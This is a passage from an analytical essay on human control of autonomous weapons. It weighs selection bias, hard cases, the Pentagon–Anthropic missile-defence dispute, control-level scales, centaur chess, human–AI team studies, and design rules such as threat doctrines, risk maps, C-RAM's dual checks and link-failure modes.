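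How reliable human operators appear depends on who kept the records. Suppose headquarters sends out 100 wrong coordinates and crews catch 30 of them. Squadrons retell all 30 successes but hear of only seven failures, so a listener would think that crews catch 81 percent. Accident investigators examine all 70 failures but learn of only three successes, so a reader of their files would think that crews catch 4 percent.

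The complaint about selection applies equally to machines. The Patriot system's shooting down of a friendly Tornado is a famous failure of automation, but cases where software correctly leaves a friendly aircraft alone go unreported. Some machine successes are famous too, such as the win over an F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. And if a missile gets through because an operator was slow to approve an interception, the public will probably remember it as an enemy success. Selection is therefore a good reason to distrust any tally of anecdotes, but it doesn't favour autonomy.

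### Hard cases and general rules

Lawyers say that hard cases make bad law. A court that bends a rule to reach a decent result in an unusual case may create a rule that works badly in ordinary cases. The Italian legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini make this kind of objection to proposals to ban all autonomy in weapons. Such a ban could cover the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, even though nobody had seriously disputed their use to defend ships and towns against missiles and shells.

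Opponents of autonomous weapons use the same objection. *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, responds to lawyers who had argued that the weapons could be lawful in some circumstances. Their examples included a battlefield without civilians and an attack on mobile launchers carrying nuclear missiles, with millions of lives at stake. Human Rights Watch and the clinic reply that one can almost always invent a lawful use for a widely condemned weapon. Defenders of cluster munitions used to cite the example of a lone military target in an empty desert, but armies went on to use the weapons widely in populated areas.

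Human Rights Watch and IHRC also rely on unusual situations when they argue that no programmer could allow in advance for the "infinite variety of unexpected contingencies" in war. This is consistent with dismissing their opponents' example of the nuclear launchers only if they mean surprises as a group, which can be common even when each kind of surprise is rare. If they based a ban on one vivid case, their own objection would apply to it.

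Where people can identify the exceptional cases, they can answer the hard-cases objection by writing a strict rule for those cases alone. The United States has done this for nuclear weapons. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promises to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. According to an essay in Providence, this is the only such requirement in all of the Pentagon's strategy and policy, although American officials keep reassuring audiences that policy always requires a human in the loop. For autonomous weapons in general, the Pentagon asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it does not define further. The United States has therefore adopted a specific safeguard against a mistaken nuclear launch, which is about as rare and grave as a case can be, without applying that safeguard to every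 ship's gun.

### Cases that nobody recognises in time

A nuclear launch is easy to classify because it involves a nuclear weapon. Most of the cases that worry defenders of human control are much harder to recognise beforehand, and this is their best reply to the objection. The strike over Serbia was an ordinary attack on a radar until 12 seconds before impact, so a rule that required a human operator only for attacks near churches would not have assigned one to it.

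A writer named Schechter expected autonomous weapons to be given the "easy targets", such as fighter jets, warships and tanks, which usually operate far from civilians. HuffPost's *Killer Robot Remix* replies that easy targets in war are something of an oxymoron. Iran Air 655 supports this, because a crew that believed it was facing an F-14 would have classed the airliner as an easy target. Scharre's proposal in War on the Rocks to automate simple tasks and keep people for decisions that depend on context has the same weakness, because a person or a piece of software first has to notice that the context matters.

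The earlier example shows how much recognition matters. Suppose the force recognises only a share *r* of the cases near protected buildings and gives those to people, while the machine decides the rest. If it recognises none, 6,099 people die. Recognising all of them would prevent 150 mistakes with 30 deaths each, or 4,500 deaths. The expected number of deaths is therefore

6,099 − 4,500*r*.

If people make every decision, 2,490 people die. Selective control leads to fewer deaths only if the force recognises more than about 80 percent of the dangerous cases. If it recognises half of them, 3,849 people die, and the force would do better to have people decide everything, even though people would make far more mistakes.

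But this reply assumes that people do equally well with or without a warning. Pietrucha's second group of crews, who found the bus full of nuns, already knew that their target might be wrong. Suppose people err in 5 percent of dangerous cases when someone has flagged the danger and in 15 percent when nobody has. If people decide every case, deaths become 5,490 − 3,000*r*, and selective control leads to fewer deaths once *r* passes about 41 percent. A case that is hard to recognise in advance is often hard for the operator too. The reply is still good, but it supports human control everywhere only if people notice a good many of the dangers that planners and software have missed.

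### The missile as an argument for autonomy

Advocates of autonomy also rely on a rare case. Most warship crews will never face a large salvo of missiles, yet navies have built automatic modes into defensive guns for that event. Anyone who says that rare cases should never affect the rules would have to reject both these modes and the human veto. The better reason to keep the automatic modes is that a ship carries these guns for the rare attack, and its crew can leave the modes off the rest of the time.

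A hypothetical missile attack also became a test question in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 24 February 2026) reports a conversation from early December between Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Michael asked whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and its models could stop them.

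The two sides disagree about how Amodei answered. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every version of the contract it had proposed would have allowed missile defence. Three days later, the Washington Post published a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). In it, a defence official said that the exchange took place in January and that the hypothetical weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile. The official summarised Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out", which Anthropic also denied.

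Anthropic was fairly clearly willing to let its models help shoot down missiles, although Amodei may still have made some remark about calling. Michael's own account, given on a podcast in March, supports this. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said the company offered an exception when he described a Chinese hypersonic missile that left only 90 seconds to respond, and another when he then described a drone swarm. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) that criticises Anthropic's ethics as inconsistent also says the company agreed to missile defence in the December talks.

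Michael's real complaint was that "exceptions doesn't work", because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Another Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." This is the hard-cases objection applied to a ban with a list of exemptions. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that programmers cannot list every future situation, but it concludes that machines should not make the decision, while Michael concludes that a supplier should not restrict it. Since they share that premise, which of them is right depends on whether it would be worse to lack an autonomous weapon in an unlisted emergency or to have one that fails in an unlisted situation.

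Michael's examples are also much narrower than the permission he wanted. He argued that intercepting a missile automatically carries little risk because the attack happens in space and "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". His other example was a laser that shoots down drones while soldiers sleep. Neither reason would apply to software choosing which people to attack in a town. The missile example also does little to test Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons, which was that current AI is "not reliable enough" to power them, as Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

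The hypothetical also combined the question of whether a person must approve each interception with the question of whether a company may limit how the military uses its product. Someone could want the Pentagon to be free of its suppliers' restrictions and still want a person to approve most attacks. The Pentagon itself told the Post that a human would stay in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons. In March it formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which cut the company off from defence work, and Anthropic said it would sue.

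### The ticking bomb

Gizmodo's *I Never Would’ve Guessed the Skynet Problem Would Come Before the Mass* compared the missile question to whether you would torture a prisoner who knew about an imminent dirty-bomb attack, a question Americans heard often after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Philosophers have studied such questions for decades because they show how an extreme case can distort a general rule.

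Henry Shue gave an early version of this objection in 1978. *Why Talk about Ticking Time-Bombs?* (Uehiro Centre, 2009) quotes his example, in which a fanatic has hidden a nuclear device in the heart of Paris, there is no time to evacuate, and the only hope is to torture him until he reveals where it is. Shue could not see how to deny that torture would be permissible in a case just like this, but he warned against drawing conclusions from it. Lawyers say that hard cases make bad law, and Shue added that "artificial cases make bad ethics".

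The distortion comes from the story's assumptions that there is a bomb, the prisoner planted it, he will tell the truth in time, and nothing else will work. Someone who accepts all this as certain may agree to torture, but an official who later applies a rule based on that agreement will have only a suspect who might know something. In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), Shue added that the story leaves out the institutions that torture requires. A government that wanted torture to work in an emergency would have to train torturers beforehand and keep them in practice, so torture would not stay rare.

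Mayerfeld goes further and argues that ticking-bomb cases do not occur and that their features make them almost impossible. Jeff McMahan, in the same symposium, thinks torture would be permissible in a few such cases but still supports an absolute legal ban, because governments could not authorise it for those cases without causing it to be used more widely. McMahan's position is more useful here because it shows that someone can fully accept an exceptional case without letting it influence the rule.

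Both sides' favourite stories about weapons assume facts that an operator may not know when deciding. In Michael's hypothetical, the approaching object is certainly a missile, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also thought it was a missile. People who tell the church story know that the building was a church and that the crew was right to steer away, but an operator watching a blurred picture has to decide without knowing either.

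The comparison fails in other respects. The strike over Serbia happened, and missile attacks do happen, so neither is artificial in Shue's sense. Torture is also wrong in itself in a way that shooting down a missile is not, and automatic fire against missiles does harm only when the target is something else. Finally, the church story is used to argue for adding a check, while the ticking bomb is used to argue for removing a prohibition. An unnecessary check usually does less damage than unnecessary torture, although a ship can be sunk if the check delays its defence.

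McMahan's worry about wider use applies to some weapons more than others. The supervised automatic defences that Scharre surveyed in 2016 had stayed within their limits fairly well, perhaps partly because a gun bolted to a warship is hard to use for anything else. General-purpose software is much easier to repurpose. If a military gets permission to use it against missiles, very little in the software prevents the same military from using it to choose targets in a town.

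### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini think that no single level of human control suits every weapon. They reject both a total ban on autonomy and a Dutch proposal that would count careful planning before launch as enough control, whatever the weapon does afterwards. In their view, control has to let people stop a failing weapon, ensure that someone can be held responsible for a crime, and leave decisions about human lives to people. The amount of control this requires varies, so they start from a scale they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

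| Level | What the program does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Does not choose targets | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack |
| L3 | Selects a target | Approves it before the attack |
| L4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises and can abort |
| L5 | Selects and attacks targets within goals set beforehand | Nothing further |

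The default is L1 or L2. States could agree to exceptions, written as if–then rules about the mission, the place and the way the weapon works. For example, L4 may be acceptable if a weapon only defends against objects such as missiles and its surroundings are predictable enough. L3 might be enough for a planned attack on a target that people have already chosen, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. It might also be enough for attacks on people in a desert or on the high seas, if no civilians are there. Weapons that circle for hours, learn from data or fly in swarms are less predictable and should normally stay at L1 or L2. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out L5 unless the weapon's area and time of operation are so limited that a person still reliably chooses the target.

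Armed forces already adjust control in this way. Britain's Brimstone missile could originally search an area for targets by itself. That did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser.

This scheme partly answers the problem of unrecognised cases, because planners only have to know what kind of attack they are making, where, and with what weapon. They don't have to know in advance that a church is standing where the radar should be. If they are in doubt, the default is more human control. The default would also interfere less with current practice than it might seem to. For example, a Ukrainian pilot who marks a truck and lets software steer the last few hundred metres is at L1.

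But the levels describe who decides, not what information that person has. Human approval did not prevent the attack on the school in Minab, so a rule for planned attacks would also have to require up-to-date evidence about the target.

The scheme is least helpful when two rare cases occur together. A warship beside a busy air route may need L4 because missiles arrive too quickly for anything else, but it also needs more human control because the next radar track may be an airliner. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules show this conflict but don't resolve it, so a commander would still have to estimate how likely the ship is to miss a missile or shoot down an airliner, and how many people each mistake would kill. Their exceptions also depend on agreement between states. A new kind of drone attack could appear well before states agree on an exception for it, and until then a person would have to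 choose each target by default.

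## How the choice between human control and autonomy is framed

Amoroso and Tamburrini's five levels progressively shift tasks from the person to the program. Others describe the choice as one between speed and judgment, deny that a choice is necessary, or move the human decision to an earlier stage. These framings direct attention to different failures, so people who agree about what happened over Serbia may still recommend different weapons.

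### One scale from control to autonomy

The best-known scale dates from 1978, when the engineers Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time, and at level 10 it ignores the person. The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are a shorter version of the same idea.

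A scale like this shows whether a weapon waits for a person before it attacks, which affects how many wrong attacks can happen in a rare situation before anyone steps in. But a weapon performs many functions, and its place on the scale depends on which function is being considered. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the system is the whole car, but on the loop if it is only the part that manages speed and distance. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, finds the same ambiguity in the Air Force's uncrewed wingmen. A pilot who "calls plays" for a drone seems to be at least on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

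The loop terms also leave out how much the person contributes. DiNapoli complains that somebody asleep at the switch is still in the loop, and that the terms draw attention away from the people who designed the switch. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but safety investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely. People were in the loop throughout, but the screens had confused them about which station was steering.

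Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to putting human control and automation at opposite ends of a single scale, because it implies that more automation must mean less control. He plots the two on separate axes. A land mine has little of either. A bicycle gives its rider a great deal of control with no automation, while an airbag is highly automated and gives the driver no control. A surgical robot has plenty of both, since its automation lets the surgeon cut more precisely.

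Treating automation and human control as separate axes works well for many weapons. A guided bomb with an abort link is far more automated than a land mine, yet its crew also have more control over it. Someone worried about hitting a church can ask for automatic steering as well as a camera and an abort command, rather than for less automation, as they would on a single scale.

Treating human control and automation as separate axes still leaves a conflict between them in missile defence. Shneiderman puts defensive weapons in the same high-automation, low-control corner as airbags, because nobody has time to intervene. He says this corner suits well-understood, predictable tasks, while complex tasks in changing conditions need high levels of both automation and control. A warship defending itself beside a busy air route has no time for human intervention, but its task is also complex and its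 conditions change. Shneiderman recommends very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring of large numbers in use for devices that must act without people. Monitoring lets airbag makers learn from thousands of crashes, but a ship's gun may go for decades without facing a real salvo.

### Speed against judgment

In a second framing, time is the scarce resource. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded the defence of North American airspace, told senators that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that it could make decisions "at the speed of relevance" and reserve people for the decisions that ethically require them. This framing fits missile defence, where six 15-second checks can use up all the time before impact. It also implies that people will judge well if they have enough time, which is easiest to test on targets that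 move slowly.

Larry Lewis describes such a case in a 2018 report for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. On 21 February 2010 an American special forces team in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, had intelligence that an attack was coming. A Predator drone spotted two SUVs driving towards the team and followed them for about three and a half hours. A pickup truck joined the SUVs. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and moved away until they were about 12 kilometres from the team.

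Analysts watching the Predator drone's video reported that children were present, but they could communicate only with the drone's crew. The crew gave the team on the ground more threatening descriptions than the analysts had given, and the team never learned about the children. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles. The pilots stopped when they saw people running away in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women often wear. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

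The crew over Serbia had nine seconds to recognise the church and change the weapon's course. The people following the convoy in Uruzgan had about three and a half hours, and they made a terrible decision. In both cases, somebody who could stop the attack did so after seeing something new, before impact over Serbia and after the first missiles in Uruzgan. Two cases can't show how often extra time helps, but they show that it isn't enough if the information doesn't reach the person deciding.

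Mary Cummings, the robotics professor whose Technology and Society article compared the helicopter shootdown with the embassy bombing, makes a similar point about fixed targets. Teams usually have plenty of time because they plan those attacks days or weeks ahead, but they can still get the target wrong, as they did with the embassy. She thinks time pressure and stress make the pilot's last look through a camera in the weapon a poor form of control, even though it can reveal that the coordinates are wrong. The church is a strong counterexample, but she is right that nobody should plan on a crew noticing such a mistake in the last 12 seconds.

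Framing the choice around speed leads to a simple policy for rare situations of automating fast engagements and leaving slow ones to people. Operators do need enough time to help, but this framing overstates the value of a human check on a slow target and makes speed seem like a reason to automate tasks that were never urgent. Scharre expected that a person could often approve targets without much delay, since homing missiles already steer themselves.

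### Human–machine teams and the chess analogy

In 2016, Scharre called humans versus machines "a false choice" and wanted weapons to combine the two. His main analogy was "advanced chess", in which a person plays with a computer's help. Garry Kasparov introduced it in 1998, the year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue. The computer caught blunders, while the person managed strategy and settled disagreements between programs. Scharre wrote that these human–machine teams, known as centaurs, were the best players in the world.

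Good evidence supported the analogy. Shoresh (2024) notes in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaurs beat both the best people and the best machines in a series of tournaments between 2005 and 2008. But Scharre wrote in a footnote that when a player has only 30 to 60 seconds per move, the person adds nothing and may even introduce errors. He expected that limit to rise as computers improved, until people added nothing however long they had. He also compared fast chess to defence against a salvo of missiles.

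Correspondence chess, in which a single game can last for years, is a good test of that prediction because the rules let players use any program. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes how he used to beat opponents who had the same tools. In one game, the programs recommended a line that won a pawn but led to an ending that nobody could win. Edwards knew this and, like an operator catching an edge case that a machine mishandles, found a different move that led to a won ending too far ahead for the programs to calculate.

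Then programs based on neural networks arrived, and within about two years that advantage had nearly disappeared. Edwards won only two more games than he lost in his championship final, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Ten players shared the title in the next final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025. According to ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025), 126 of its games were draws, and the other ten were won only because one player had died.

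These draws show that people with almost unlimited time can no longer add enough to the programs' play to beat one another. They don't prove that people make the programs worse. Perfect play in chess may well lead to a draw, so a person who improved a program's play slightly might have no way to show it.

Computers have also taken over the job of choosing between chess programs. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen, whose earlier writing Scharre had cited, recalls that the person in a centaur mostly decided which program to follow when the programs disagreed. He describes a newer system that combines up to ten differently trained programs and switches between them when one gets stuck. It played better than the original program alone and did better on puzzles designed to be hard for computers. A second opinion can therefore be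 useful even when it comes from another program, as long as that program makes different mistakes.

Shoresh's own experiment supports the same conclusion. He paired a chess program that imitates human players with a much stronger one and found that the pair could in principle beat either alone. A third program learned when to rely on each, and did so better than a chess expert.

Chess is also an easy environment for a machine, because a chess program has the exact position of every piece and an opponent can't disguise any of them. A person looking at the same board has no extra information, whereas the crew over Serbia could see that headquarters' coordinates were wrong. Chess is therefore good evidence about people who second-guess a stronger machine only when they have no information the machine lacks.

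*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning? (2026)*, a review of chess research, suggests that people may still help a much stronger machine by setting its goals, choosing tools and handling exceptions. On individual moves, they have far more chances to worsen its choice than to improve it. The claim about exceptions would support a human fail-safe, but it is mostly conjecture. Only seven of the review's 84 groups of studies measured whether people and AI did better together than either did alone.

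### What experiments on teams have found

Experiments outside chess have measured this directly. If *P*(*H*), *P*(*A*) and *P*(*H* + *A*) are the performance of the person, the AI and the two together, the team is better than both only when

*P*(*H* + *A*) − max{*P*(*H*), *P*(*A*)} > 0.

Researchers call this synergy. A team can easily beat the person alone and still fail this test.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, teams of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI. They fell short of that better performer mainly in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a weapon operator does. When people were better than the AI, the team did 0.46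 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the team did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

Two tasks from one study illustrate the difference. The last column below is a rough calculation of how well a team would do if it picked the right answer whenever either partner had it, assuming the partners' mistakes were independent.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | With perfect choices |
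|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

Both teams could have done much better than the AI. The bird-watchers achieved most of the possible gain, while the people reading reviews made the AI's results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, the better a weapon performs overall, the less likely its operator is to recognise the unusual case in which their own judgment is better.

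Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that human-AI teams were improving. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that included the AI working alone, teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better partner working alone. The agents may have misread some papers, and the human checks on their work were small, but the two analyses used almost entirely different studies.

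Neither average answers the question for rare, high-stakes situations, because most of these experiments count every mistake equally. In the earlier example of 100,000 recommended attacks, the machine alone is right 99.9 percent of the time, and the operator's vetoes lower that to about 98 percent. A meta-analysis would count the team as worse than the machine alone, even if the few wrong attacks the operator stopped mattered far more than the many sound ones the operator blocked.

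Defenders of human-machine teaming still need evidence that people catch the machine's rare mistakes, and the evidence so far is discouraging. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which teams of people and AI did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks with examples unlike the AI's training data. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier (2026)* describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions.

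The design of the team may be part of the problem. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, which is the usual arrangement for a human in the loop. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results when the person and the AI divided the work, although those studies may have differed in other ways. C-RAM, Scharre's model for weapons, combines the two arrangements. The software alone aims the gun, but the operator repeats the software's check for friendly aircraft.

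"Teaming" therefore describes a goal. Calling the choice between human control and autonomy false doesn't settle whether the person's or the machine's decision should prevail when the two differ, which is the decision that matters in rare, high-stakes situations.

### Control before the attack

The last framing places the important human decisions before the attack. In his Modern War Institute essay, Santoro argues that human control belongs mainly in the design of the system. Soldiers who see a white van, for example, have to weigh the risk of ignoring a threat against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro thinks commanders and lawyers should set that balance beforehand, so that it doesn't vary with how tired or frightened each soldier is.

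One can write this as a threshold. With *W* and *M* as in the break-even test, and *P* as the probability that the van is dangerous, attacking does less expected harm when

*P* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If attacking a harmless van is 20 times as bad as missing a dangerous one, the system should attack only when *P* is above about 95 percent. Calm people in an office are probably better at choosing that figure than a frightened soldier at a checkpoint. But the threshold protects civilians only if the system's estimate of *P* is accurate. If a classifier assigns a 99 percent probability to a wedding party being a convoy of fighters, the wedding party will meet the threshold for attack. Such estimates are least reliable in unforeseen situations, so even with a strict threshold, there must be some other way to notice when an estimate is wrong.

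Santoro would still have operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a change in its pattern of attacks. This is more realistic than asking them to second-guess every shot, but it takes time. Suppose a fault raises the share of wrong attacks from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Over 100 attacks, the faulty system would make one mistake on average, but a healthy system would still have about a 10 percent chance of making at least one. An operator who waited for three mistakes would typically wait about 300 attacks, and would also have to learn that each of the three was a mistake. This kind of monitoring can stop a fault from repeating, but it would not have saved the church, which was a single case.

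Lewis reaches a similar position from evidence about real operations. He found that about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In May 2011, soldiers in Kunar province saw four people on a ridge near a position from which the enemy had attacked before. None wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles and using their headscarves to carry it. The resulting attack killed one girl and wounded four other children.

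Such cases, like the mistaken shootdowns, don't show how often human approval fails, but Lewis has better evidence for the alternative. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan began studying normal civilian activity in an area before operating there. It also placed snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery and bombs less. These changes left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under fire. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent loss of effectiveness and no increase in the force's own casualties. Other things changed in the war over those years, so the new procedures may not explain the whole decline.

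Lewis also found that, for a time in Afghanistan, drone strikes caused civilian casualties at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft. People approved both kinds of strike, so human approval can't explain the difference. He blames complicated command arrangements and poor information sharing, which were also the problems in Uruzgan.

Cummings would replace "meaningful human control" with two layers of "meaningful human certification". A senior person would certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Separately, engineers would have to prove that the weapon can identify and attack such targets better than people can. She would also end American arms manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents. That might help with unforeseen faults, since a company that has to pay for them has more reason to look for them. But Cummings conceded in 2019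 that engineers could not predict with much confidence how these systems would behave in unforeseen conditions.

### One target or a class of targets

Deciding in advance usually means describing a class of targets and letting the weapon find targets that fit. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between this and choosing a particular person to attack, provided the information is equally good, though many people feel that it is morally worse. Suppose a soldier shoots a man because he is in enemy territory, wears the enemy's uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. A base's automatic defences could attack anyone who meets the same conditions. In her view, any difference between the two depends on which works better in practice.

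The shooting in Kunar supports part of this argument. The soldiers chose particular people to attack, but they did so by applying a description: men without headscarves, digging at a known firing position, with something like a weapon. Looking at individuals did not give the soldiers a deeper understanding of who they were.

Davidovic's condition that the information be equally good is harder to meet than it sounds, however, because a description written in advance can't include what happens afterwards. If the man with the rocket launcher drops it and raises his hands, a soldier can see that he is surrendering, but a weapon will detect this only if its instructions cover surrender and its sensors can recognise it. Davidovic allows for practical differences of this kind, but this means her argument gives the least support to autonomy in unforeseen cases, where the earlier description is most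 likely to differ from what a soldier would see at the time.

A mistake in a weapon's target description can also do more damage than a soldier's mistaken choice of target. If enemy fighters have dressed prisoners in captured uniforms, a soldier who discovers this after one shot can stop, but a weapon that attacks everyone in that uniform will continue until somebody changes its instructions.

### Whether advance decisions can cover the unforeseen

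Santoro replied to the novelty objection that settled rules are most valuable when a situation is confusing. He is right about rules that limit harm whatever its cause. Lewis lists decisions that, well before the launch, could have prevented the loss of the Navy Hornet in 2003. For example, planners could have set up corridors for aircraft returning to base, but had not. They could have seen the value of keeping friendly aircraft away from Patriot launchers without predicting that interference would produce a false missile track. Limits on where a weapon can operate, for how long and how many times it can fire also reduce harm whatever its cause.

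A general condition, such as requiring positive identification of a radar before attacking it, can cover surprises that planners didn't foresee. But it would still allow an attack on a real radar with a bus stopped beside it. Planners could add a rule against attacking when civilian vehicles are close, but then the enemy might park a bus beside every radar, and somebody would have to decide whether the rule still made sense.

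In the remaining case, the target fits its description and the sensors detect nothing unusual, but the attack is still wrong for a reason nobody wrote down. A ceasefire may have begun an hour earlier, or the commander in the bunker may be arranging to surrender. Decisions made in advance can limit the damage from such an attack, but they can't identify it as a mistake. An operator can, but only if they learn the reason before the weapon strikes.

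## Designs and rules that reserve people for exceptional cases

An operator who must approve every attack has little time to work out why one of them is wrong. Many designers therefore prefer to have the machine handle ordinary engagements and a person handle the exceptional ones. The operator then sees fewer cases, and a larger share of them deserve a veto.

Reserving people for exceptional cases makes autonomy the default, so a person gets involved only if somebody recognises the exception or the machine detects it. The reverse arrangement makes human approval the default and autonomy the exception. Under that arrangement, two statements by Britain's armed forces minister are compatible: that there "must be a human in the loop" and that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required". Carey calls them contradictory in his Lieber Institute essay.

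### Sorting engagements by threat

The commander of an Aegis ship makes part of this decision before an attack begins, by choosing a set of rules, called a doctrine, for the expected threats. For example, a commander who expects sea-skimming missiles might let the system fire at them by itself but require approval for anything it identifies as an aircraft. Carey thinks this works at sea because a warship is slow, largely defensive and has many people for each machine.

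But sorting by threat requires identifying the threat correctly, and several crews and machines have failed to do so. The crew of the Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, mistook two Super Hornets for cruise missiles and fired at them. Under the rules in the example, a system that made the same mistake could fire on the aircraft without human approval.

Commanders can reduce this problem by basing the rules on measurements instead of labels. A system allowed to fire by itself only at objects below 1,000 feet would have needed approval to attack Iran Air 655, which Aegis correctly tracked climbing to almost 13,000 feet. But the rule would not protect a jet coming in to land on a carrier, and it would delay the response to a missile diving from high altitude.

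### Limits on place, time and target

Choosing one set of rules for a whole mission works less well for drones. Carey points out that a drone may pass over a village, friendly troops and empty enemy ground on the same flight. If the commander sets the rules to suit the village, the drone loses most of the benefit of autonomy over the empty ground. The commander may also have no communications link for changing the rules in flight.

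Carey proposes that each drone carry a map. Commanders divide the area into cells, grade the risk in each and set a maximum level of autonomy for a limited time. Each type of drone also has a certified rating for how well it performs each task. In a cell without civilians or friendly troops, a suitable drone could attack a defined class of targets by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and any other would need a person's direct control. When the drone crosses a boundary or the time limit expires, it drops to its most restrictive mode unless the map contains a new authorization.

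The drone can follow these limits without a link, using a clock and an estimate of its own position. That estimate drifts if an enemy jams satellite navigation, so Carey would not certify a drone to act alone in a cell where its position estimate could be too far off.

A map can handle exceptions that stay in one place if it is correct. The planners who thought the school in Minab was part of a military base would probably have graded its cell accordingly. Carey concedes that "the real work" is getting the grades right and keeping them right as the battle moves.

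Short time limits make exceptions that move less likely to arise while the limit runs. If a bus drives through an otherwise empty cell once every 50 hours on average, at random times, the chance that at least one arrives is about 1 percent in a 30-minute window and about 18 percent in a ten-hour window.

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) proposes adding limits on the types of target and the situations in which units may use autonomous weapons. Planners would complete a checklist for each mission. Deveraux warns against imposing many sweeping restrictions, because most sensible limits depend on the operation. One of the study's historical precedents is the mine, which attacks without anyone watching. Mines also show why time limits matter, since an old mine can kill a farmer decades after the war ends.

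### C-RAM's two checks

C-RAM automates part of its protection against a rare case, a friendly aircraft in the line of fire. The software has no-fire sectors, and the operator also checks for aircraft. Both safeguards apply to every shot, so no one has to recognise a case as exceptional first.

The operator's second check adds more when it draws on different information from the software's. Suppose the software misses 1 friendly aircraft in 1,000 and the operator misses 3 in 10. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same aircraft 3 times in 10,000. If the operator uses the same radar tracks as the software, neither can see an aircraft that is missing from those tracks, and the rate stays close to 1 in 1,000. A camera or a radio call to air-traffic control would help more than checking the same tracks again.

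Requiring both checks also blocks more justified shots. If the software wrongly blocks 1 percent of them and the operator independently blocks 2 percent, the base loses about 3 percent of them.

### When the link fails

A remote operator can handle exceptional cases only while the link works, so designers must decide what the weapon does if the link fails. Scharre distinguishes three responses. A fail-safe weapon stops attacking, a fail-dangerous weapon continues its task although nobody can correct it, and a fail-deadly weapon attacks because it has lost contact.

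The Air Force's plan for its uncrewed wingmen to fly home after losing contact is fail-safe. A Ukrainian drone that keeps flying at the truck its pilot marked after losing contact is fail-dangerous, but only to a limited degree, because a person has already chosen the truck. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy similarly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves if communications failed.

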